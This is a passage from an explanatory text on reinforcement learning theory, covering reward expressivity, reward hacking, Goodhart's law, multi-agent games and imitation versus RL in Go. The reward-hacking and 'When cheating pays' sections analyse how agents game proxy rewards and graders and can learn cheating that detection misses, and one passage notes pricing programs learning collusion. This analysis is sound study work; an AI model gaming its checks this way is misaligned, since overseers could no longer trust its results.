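Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t \cdot A$ be the history A with the step $t$ put in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

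$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\left[u(A) - u(B)\right]$$

for some discount factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two histories may make the difference between them matter less, but it can't reverse the preference. With all five axioms, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is the usual formula for a return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

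Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. The delivery robot's safe route had a return of 8, and its short route had a return of 10 and a 10% chance of a collision. A designer who allows collisions in at most 5% of episodes prefers the safe route, because the short one breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot takes the safe route if a coin lands heads, and the designer chooses the route only if it lands tails. Choosing the safe route gives a return of 8, while choosing the short one gives an average return of 9 and a 5% chance of a collision, which the limit allows. The designer now prefers the short route, which violates independence because the coin flip changed both options in the same way. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

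The theorem therefore does not settle whether the reward hypothesis is true. As Murphy points out, that depends on what "goals and purposes" means. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to rule out goals that cannot be compared or have no common scale. A supporter could reply that such goals are not fully worked out, since an agent that must choose between two of them still has to do something.

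### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead of preferences between histories. They let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is a grid on which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

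A smaller version shows why. Suppose an agent comes to two forks, one after the other, and can turn left or right at each. Either turn at the first fork leads to the second. The designer wants it to turn the same way both times. At the first fork the reward is $a$ for left and $b$ for right, and at the second it is $c$ for left and $d$ for right. The four policies have these returns:

| Turns | Return | Acceptable |
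|---|---|---|
| Left, left | $a + c$ | Yes |
| Right, right | $b + d$ | Yes |
| Left, right | $a + d$ | No |
| Right, left | $b + c$ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones. The task also violates the fifth axiom, because the better second turn is whichever direction the agent turned first.

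The problem goes away if the state includes the agent's previous turn, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for repeating it. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves this kind of example by constructing such states. So the theorem limits what a reward can express under a given description of the state, and a better description can remove the limit. Adding this history makes the task larger, though. An agent that has to remember its last ten left or right turns may need 1,024 times as many states.

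In another kind of example from Abel and colleagues' paper, a designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two policies, but this is less troubling because they produce exactly the same behaviour.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that, given a task and a finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Few designers want a random set of policies, so these results don't show how often a real task is impossible to express. Their proof that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments,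 but no single reward that works in both, is a more practical warning.

### One reward or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) responded to Silver and colleagues by arguing against relying on a single number as the reward. The alternative is to give the agent several rewards and keep them separate. A self-driving taxi, for example, could have one for safety, one for punctuality and one for energy use.

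Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. In the task with two forks, suppose the first reward is +1 for turning left at the first fork and −1 for turning left at the second, and the second reward is the negative of the first. Turning the same way twice gives 0 on both rewards. Any other pair of turns gives −1 on one of them, so a designer who requires at least 0 on each gets exactly the two acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that involve no chance, some combination of rewards characterises that set. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because an agent that flips a coin at each fork also averages 0 on both rewards, but turns the same way only half the time.

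A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine several rewards into one, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose a taxi has three routes. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme routes always gets at least 5 and the compromise always gets 4, so no choice of weights makes the compromise the best route.

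But a designer who wants the compromise can still use a single reward, such as the lower of the two scores at the end of the trip, which gives the compromise 4 and the other routes 0. Silver and colleagues had already pointed out that one number can represent trade-offs between objectives and different attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues add that any preferences that need several rewards must violate at least one of the axioms in their paper.

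The scalar view seems right for a designer who already knows every trade-off and whose preferences satisfy the axioms. But designers often don't know how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a small risk. Separate rewards let them see how the agent does on each objective and set a minimum for safety without first deciding how much of one objective to trade for another.

### The proxy and the true objective

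Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer may not find it. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the measurable stand-in the agent trains on. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the true objective.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when this is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

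$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and the true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. One proxy leaves out the kitchen, and another counts only the attic.

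| What the robot cleans | True return | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen on 90% of days, otherwise nothing | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. The proxy for attic and bedroom is not hackable as long as the robot follows the same plan every day, because it never reverses the true reward's ordering of two plans. It gives the same score for cleaning only the attic as for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but a tie does not make a proxy hackable.

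In the last row, the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen on only 90% of days, which breaks the tie. Its proxy return is now 0.9, lower than the 1 for always cleaning just the attic, but its true return is 1.8, higher than the attic's 1. So this proxy is also hackable once the robot can act at random.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite Markov decision process. If the agent can use any stochastic policy and neither reward gives all policies the same return, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. A proxy that multiplies the true reward by 2 keeps this order, as does one that adds potential-based shaping. A proxy that leaves out something the designer cares about fails unless it still ranks all policies in the same order.

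The reason is that an expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it. If policies are points on a map, each reward is a hillside with a constant slope. A walker can always find a step that goes up one hillside and down another, unless both slope the same way. With a finite set of policies, the walker can only jump between a few isolated points, and there may be no jump that goes up one hillside and down the other. This is why the proxy for attic and bedroom was safe among fixed plans.

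Skalse and colleagues proved that the same result holds even if we consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are almost deterministic. This is because each set contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Even among fixed plans, safety depends on the exact values. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each room, while the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. This pair of reward functions is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the proxy gives 1 point for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms.

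The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every pair of policies, including pairs an agent would never come across in training. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair of reward functions is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a robot that maximises the proxy for attic and bedroom cleans at least those two rooms, which is a large improvement if it used to clean nothing.

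*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and others, which starts from a reference policy. The definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gets a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the robot already cleans all three rooms on 90% of days and nothing on the rest, for a true return of 2.7. Training on the proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom gives it no reason to keep cleaning the kitchen. If it cleans just those two rooms every day, its true return falls to 2. Under this definition, the same proxy can be safe for training a robot that cleans poorly but harmful for one that already cleans well.

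### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RL this usually means that as the agent trains on a proxy, the true return rises at first and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically.

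A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a flat-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies. Each reward is an arrow, and the return grows steadily in the arrow's direction. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy roughly along the proxy's arrow until it reaches a side of the solid. The policy can then move only along that side, and the new direction may lead away from the true objective.

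Suppose that each time a program answers a question, it chooses whether to check its work and whether to pad the answer with confident phrases. The proxy reward gives 1 point for checking and 0.5 for padding. The designer values checking at 1 but padding at −0.5. At the start, the program does each half the time. Training moves it twice as fast towards checking as towards padding, because checking brings twice the reward.

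| Stage | Checks | Pads | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Edge reached | 100% | 75% | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Up to the edge, where the program always checks, the gain from checking outweighs the harm from padding. After that, the program can increase its proxy return only by padding more, so the true return falls, although neither reward has changed.

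Karwowski and colleagues used this picture to derive a rule for stopping early. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow. The designer stops training before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{length of the proxy's arrow}$$

The left-hand side is small when training moves almost perpendicular to the proxy. The return would then fall under some reward within the angle θ of the proxy, and the designer can't rule out that this is the true reward. In the example, the proxy's arrow has a length of 1.118 and the angle is about 53°, so the threshold is 0.894. The proxy return rises by 1.118 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 0.5 on the second, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is highest. If the designer knew that the angle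 was below about 26°, training could safely continue to the end.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small, randomly generated environments with random pairs of rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it often stopped when the true return would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than the designer assumed. Nobody has a simple way to measure this angle for a language model, so the rule is more useful for explaining why limiting optimisation can help than as a practical procedure.

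### When cheating pays

Karwowski and colleagues compare Goodhart's law to an exam, where grades reflect knowledge until students have a strong enough incentive to cheat. The strength of that incentive depends on how the exam is scored.

Suppose an agent can't solve a task. If it fails honestly, it gets 0. If it cheats, it gets 1 when nobody notices and $-c$ when it is caught, which happens with probability $p$. The expected reward from cheating is then

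$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-c) = 1 - p - pc$$

Cheating pays when this is above 0, which means when

$$c < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the grader catches 20% of cheating, the penalty has to be more than 4 to make cheating worse than failing. If it catches half, the penalty has to be more than 1, and if it catches only 1%, more than 99.

If the grader scores detected cheating as a plain failure, $c$ is 0, and the agent never loses anything by cheating. Even with a 99% detection rate, cheating brings an average reward of 0.01, while honest failure brings 0. Better detection shrinks this advantage, but only perfect detection removes it.

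An agent that cheats gives up its chance of succeeding honestly. If that chance is $q$, cheating has the higher expected reward only when the penalty $c$ is below $(1-p-q)/p$. With a 20% detection rate and a 50% chance of honest success, any penalty above 1.5 makes honesty the better choice. If the chance of honest success is 80%, cheating has no advantage even without a penalty. So the incentive to cheat is strongest on tasks that the agent can't do.

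Punishing honest failure, which a designer might do to discourage wrong answers, strengthens the incentive to cheat. If an agent that can't solve the task gets −1 for failing honestly, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever the penalty $c$ for cheating is below $(2-p)/p$. At $p = 0.2$, the penalty must now exceed 9 instead of 4 to deter cheating.

The detection rate can also change during training. A penalty of 10 deters a kind of cheating that the grader catches 20% of the time, but deterring one that it catches 5% of the time takes a penalty above 19. If the agent tries both, training with the penalty of 10 discourages the first and reinforces the second, so the agent can learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

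A very large penalty can cancel the reward for correct, honest answers when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 99 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of these answers. Such an answer then earns 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0 on average, which is no better than an honest failure.

### How often training finds the bad policy

These calculations show which policies have a higher return, but an agent has to discover cheating by exploring, like any other behaviour. If cheating requires two unusual actions in a row, and the agent takes each of them 1% of the time, it will cheat about once in 10,000 attempts. Under group-relative scoring, a successful cheat gets the same advantage as a correct answer. But a single update may change the policy very little, and the agent may not cheat again for thousands of attempts.

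Longer training makes such discoveries more likely. If a kind of cheating has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts. What happens next depends on the learning rate, the other answers in the group and how similar the cheating is to things the agent already does. None of these factors appears in the inequality or in the definition of a hackable pair.

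The 19.3% figure from Karwowski and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. They computed each policy from the environment's known rules, so their agents didn't have to learn by trial and error. They also chose the rewards at random, whereas a designer tries to make the proxy resemble the true objective.

An agent may also behave well on a proxy reward only because it has not yet found a policy that scores higher. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that, with improved optimisation, learned to move by cartwheeling and scored so high that it broke the simulator. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore limited evidence about how a stronger one will behave with the same reward.

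## Several learners in one game: the theory

The theorems so far assume an environment whose rules stay the same. When the environment includes another learning agent, the best action can change even though the rules of the game stay fixed.

### Markov games

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the single-agent model to several players. In a *Markov game*, each player chooses an action from its own set, and the next state depends on the current state and all the players' actions. Each player $i$ has its own reward, $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and tries to maximise its own discounted return. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a table of payoffs, such as the one for rock-paper-scissors. Littman later noted, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, that mathematicians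 had results about the same model in 1953, under the name "stochastic games", before anyone had introduced Markov decision processes.

A player can treat the others as part of its environment, but that environment changes as they learn. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Against an opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, playing paper has a value of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If the opponent learns to play scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, the value of paper falls to −0.25, and an estimate learned from the earlier games is out of date. The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the environment stays fixed, so it doesn't apply here.

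### Best responses and equilibria

In a *zero-sum* game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a *cooperative* game, all players receive the same reward, so their only problem is to coordinate. Most negotiations are *mixed-motive* games. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a deal to no deal, but they disagree about the price.

A *best response* is the strategy (the game theorist's word for a policy) that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own.

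Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give the example of a couple, Monica and Gary, who choose separately between a movie and a football game. If both choose the movie, Monica gets 2 points and Gary gets 1. If both choose football, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Meeting at the movie is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the football game. In a third equilibrium, each picks their own favourite with probability 2/3. They often miss each other, so each expects only 2/3 of a point, less than either would get by meeting at either event.

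### Self-play that goes in circles

*Self-play* means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, which gives it opponents of about its own strength. Suppose each new version in rock-paper-scissors learns the best response to the previous one. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, which looks like constant progress, but version 4 is the same as version 1.

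The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Any other mixture favours some action, and the opponent can exploit that. Littman points out that the players need randomness because they choose at the same time. In games with alternating turns and nothing hidden, such as backgammon, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one.

One way to stop the circling is *fictitious play*, in which each new version plays a best response to the average of all earlier versions. If the first version plays rock and ties go to the action unused for longest, the versions play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. After 96 versions, 31 have played rock, 32 paper and 33 scissors. An opponent of this mixture can win only about 0.01 points per game on average. The newest version still plays a single action and loses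 every game to an opponent who knows which one, so the agent has to use the average. It can do this by picking one past version at random before each game and playing as that version until the end (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*). The drawback is that every new version requires solving a whole RL problem.

### Learning from regret

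Players can reach the same average with less computation by tracking *regret*. A player's regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the player earned. In an example from Neller and Lanctot, a player chooses rock against paper and loses 1 point. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors +1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under *regret matching*, the player next chooses each action in proportion to its total positive regret, so it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it plays scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

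If both players in a zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, state that if each player's average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies. To see why, let $u$ be the average amount Ann has won from Bob per game. Ann's regret is below ε, so no fixed strategy of hers would have won more than $u + ε$ per game against Bob's average strategy. Bob's regret is also below ε, so no strategy of his can hold Ann's average strategy below $u − ε$. When both play their average strategies, Ann therefore wins at least $u − ε$ per game, and since no other strategy would win her more than $u + ε$, she can gain at most 2ε by switching. The same argument works for Bob.

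This result, too, covers only the averages. In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of regret-minimising methods in zero-sum games where the equilibrium uses every action. They proved that from almost every starting point, the players' current strategies return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often. Averaging strategies is easy when they are stored as tables of probabilities, but much harder when they are neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour.

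### A pull towards a fixed policy

Regularisation can make the current policy itself settle down. *Magnetic mirror descent*, an algorithm from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, pulls every update towards a fixed policy ρ, the "magnet":

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left[\pi_t(a)\, \rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\, e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}$$

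Here $q_t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ against the current opponent, η is the step size and α is the strength of the pull. If the magnet gives every action equal probability and α and η are both 1, the update multiplies each probability by $e^{q}$, takes the square root and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The square root brings the probabilities closer together. When α is 0, there is no pull and no square root.

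The table follows an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors against an identical copy of itself. It starts with rock 80% of the time.

| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors with the pull | Rock, paper, scissors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 76%, 19%, 5% |
| 3 | 34%, 41%, 25% | 39%, 59%, 2% |
| 5 | 31%, 36%, 33% | 9%, 88%, 3% |
| 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.5%, 22%, 77% |

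The pull moves the equilibrium in most games, but not in this one, because the magnet already plays each action a third of the time. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. With a pull of strength α = 1, the policy settles at about 37%, 39% and 24%, and an opponent who always plays paper beats it by an average of 0.13 points per game. With α = 0.1, it settles at about 27%, 50% and 23%. Sokota and colleagues proved that the policy approaches this shifted equilibrium exponentially fast if the step size is small enough, but a weaker pull requires smaller steps.

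In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) added a similar pull to the reward instead. They proved that an agent can reach the exact equilibrium by repeatedly solving the altered game and using each solution as the next reference policy. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), no comparable proof is known for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet changes or the pull fades during training.

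Rudolph and colleagues compared learning algorithms in 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information. They found that ordinary policy-gradient methods with regularisation did at least as well as methods based on fictitious play or regret. This is useful to developers because the ordinary methods are simpler. But the comparison included only one algorithm from each of the other two families, and each run stopped after 10 million steps.

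### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a result against any opponent. John von Neumann proved that the most a player can secure when the opponent knows its strategy equals the least to which the opponent can hold it:

$$\max_{x} \min_{y} u(x,y) = \min_{y} \max_{x} u(x,y)$$

This number is the *value of the game*. At an equilibrium, the opponent is already doing as much damage as it can, so the player does at least as well if the opponent changes strategy. The equilibrium strategy protects the player against the strongest opponent but doesn't exploit weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each action a third of the time averages 0 against everyone, even an opponent who always plays rock and would lose every game to paper.

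Littman built this idea into Q-learning by replacing the highest value in the update with the value that the agent can guarantee against any opponent. He tested the resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, on a small soccer game, then froze each trained policy and trained a challenger to beat it. An ordinary Q-learner trained in self-play had won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76% against a hand-written program, but it won none against its challenger. A high win rate against particular opponents can therefore hide a weakness that another opponent could learn to exploit. The minimax-Q agent trained in self-play won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger, below the 50% that an exact solution would guarantee, and Littman concluded that training had not converged.

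The guarantee fails with three players, even if their rewards add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player gives 1 point to each of them. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages 0 points. But if two players always choose heads, a third who keeps choosing at random is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 point per game on average. Equilibrium means only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and here two have changed.

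When interests are mixed, even two players can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still do badly, because their strategies may belong to different equilibria. If Monica follows the equilibrium in which they meet at the movie, and Gary follows the one in which they meet at the football game, both get 0. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee the same value.

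Minimising regret also achieves less in these games. It leads the players' average play only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have done better by playing a single fixed action throughout. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a result showing that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

### Hidden cards and bluffing

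In poker, a player has to act without knowing the full state. Zinkevich and colleagues use the term *information set* for a group of states that a player can't tell apart. The player therefore has to use the same action probabilities in every state in the set.

A small poker game shows why a good player bluffs at random. Ann and Bob each put 1 chip in the pot. Ann draws a high or a low card with equal probability, and only she sees it. She can then check or bet another chip. If she checks, she shows the card and wins the pot with a high card or loses it with a low one. If she bets, Bob either folds and gives up the pot, or adds a chip to see the card. Ann should always bet with a high card, so her only decision is how often to bluff by betting with a low one.

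| How often Ann bluffs with a low card | Bob's best reply to a bet | Ann's gain from betting a high card | Ann's average gain per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 1 | 0 |
| One time in three | Either | 1 if he folds, 2 if he calls | 1/3 |
| Always | Call | 2 | 0 |

If Ann bluffs one time in three when she has a low card, a quarter of her bets are bluffs. When Bob calls, he wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise. He averages −1, the same as if he folds, so neither choice reduces her gain. Her bluffs also have to be unpredictable. If she bluffed with every third low card, an opponent who noticed could fold whenever she wasn't due to bluff. At the equilibrium, Bob also calls at random, two times in three, because otherwise Ann would gain by bluffing more or less often.

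The third column shows that the value of betting a high card depends on what Ann would have done with a low card. If she never bluffs, a good opponent folds and she wins only 1 chip. The same bet can win 2 if she bluffs often enough for Bob to call. In chess, by contrast, a program can work out the best move from the position on the board, without considering what it would have done in another position.

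Bob's values likewise depend on Ann's whole strategy. To evaluate a call, he has to weight each card she might hold by how likely she was to bet with it. Perolat and colleagues write this as an average over the possible histories $h$ in an information set $x$:

$$Q^i(x,a) = \frac{\sum_{h \in x} \rho^{-i}(h)\, Q^i(h,a)}{\sum_{h \in x} \rho^{-i}(h)}$$

where $\rho^{-i}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to $h$. If Ann changes how often she bluffs, these weights change, and so does the value of calling.

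Zinkevich and colleagues introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which uses the same weights to keep a separate regret for each action in each information set. They proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets in the separate sets, so a program can reduce each one independently. This let them find a near-equilibrium for a simplified form of two-player poker with about 1.65 × 10¹² states, compared with about 9 × 10¹⁷ in the full game. Within the simplified game, the best opponent could win only 0.0022 small bets per hand, but an opponent who uses distinctions between hands that the simplified game ignores might win more.

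### Punishing another player

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can also influence each other through threats. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, although both would prefer that they both cooperate.

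Now let the game continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of γ. Both players use the following strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round:

$$3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}$$

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

$$5 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

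Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3 \ge 5 - 4\gamma \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma \ge 0.5$$

At γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting 5.4, so the threat fails. If γ is the chance that the game continues after each round, the threat works when the game lasts at least two rounds on average. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate again.

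The threat works only if the game has no known last round. If the players know which round is last, both defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Their choices in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

Permanent retaliation is risky if players can misread each other. With a 1% chance per round that someone mistakes cooperation for defection, cooperation has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A milder strategy returns to cooperating after two rounds of punishment. Against this strategy, a defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. The threat therefore works only if $\gamma + \gamma^2 \ge 1$, so γ must be at least about 0.62.

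Retaliation differs from a negative reward set by the designer because it is part of another player's strategy and leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged. The punished player still gets +1 per round, which is a punishment only because mutual cooperation would have brought 3. The player who retaliates also gets 1 instead of 3. A designer could instead subtract 3 points from the reward for every defection. Defecting would then bring 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating would still bring 3 and 0. Cooperation would be the best choice even in a single round, where retaliation is impossible. Retaliation works only if the game is likely to continue and the other player notices the defection. An agent can learn to retaliate only if its observations include what the other player did earlier.

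### Many possible outcomes

Cooperation is only one equilibrium of the repeated game, and always defecting is another. The *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, shows that there can be many more. Its standard form for two players is that, if both are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any pair of average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1.

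Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Ann might cooperate in every round while Bob alternates between cooperating and defecting, with each punishing any departure from this pattern by defecting forever. Ann then averages 1.5 per round and Bob averages 4. At γ = 0.9, this is an equilibrium, because if Ann defected, she would get only 1 per round afterwards and do worse overall. An outcome that is good for the players can also be bad for everyone else, as when two sellers keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war. Pricing programs can learn to do this.

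So even if we know that two trained agents have reached an equilibrium, we can infer little about whether the result is efficient or fair. The folk theorem also does not predict which equilibrium learning agents will reach, or whether they will reach one. Littman wrote in his retrospective that, after several more papers on games that are not zero-sum, it was still "not really clear" that such games could be meaningfully solved.

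## Learning from examples and learning from consequences: direct comparisons

In theory, a network trained to win can choose different moves from one trained to predict an expert's moves. To find out how much this matters on real tasks, researchers have trained the same kind of network both ways and compared the results. The two methods usually differ in both their objective and who produces the training data, so either or both can cause a difference in results.

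### The same network trained twice on Go

In Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 × 19 lines to surround territory. The game suits this comparison because many expert games have been recorded and the rules determine a clear winner.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. They first trained a network to predict an expert's next move, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move correctly in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from another group. They then trained a copy of the network further with RL. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the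 original network.

The two networks had the same structure, so the difference must come from the extra training. The RL copy started with everything the original had learned from experts, so the result shows what RL can add to imitation but not what RL can do alone.

The full AlphaGo program searches ahead through possible continuations and uses a policy network to decide which moves to look at. The supervised network worked better in this role than the RL network, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one.

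In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the same company used RL to train AlphaGo Zero only by self-play, starting from random play (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). For comparison, they trained a second network with the same architecture on human games, and it predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set. This network played better at first and remained the better predictor of human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

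This comparison is cleaner because AlphaGo Zero did not start from human play. But it had far more data, generating 4.9 million games in about three days, while the supervised network had a fixed collection. It also had the exact rules of Go, so it could easily simulate any sequence of moves. Few tasks outside games offer these advantages. A robot that breaks when it falls, or a negotiator who needs a person on the other side, can't practise millions of times as easily.

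### How errors compound in imitation

An imitator has few examples of situations that the expert avoids. A mistake can lead it into one of these situations, where it is more likely to make another. For instance, a car that copies a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane may respond badly once it drifts towards the edge. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound on the damage. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach, and the task has $T$ steps, each worth at most 1 point. The chance that the imitator leaves the expert's path at some stage is at most $εT$. After that it may lose up to $T$ points, so

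$$\text{expected loss} \le \varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound on the loss is 100 points, which is every point in the run. If the imitator could recover immediately from each mistake, it would lose only 1 point on average.

The bound is a worst case. An imitator that loses every step from its first mistake onward loses about 37 points on average in 100 steps. For short tasks, the loss grows roughly with the square of the length. At the same error rate, the imitator loses an average of 0.53 points in 10 steps and 1.97 in 20.

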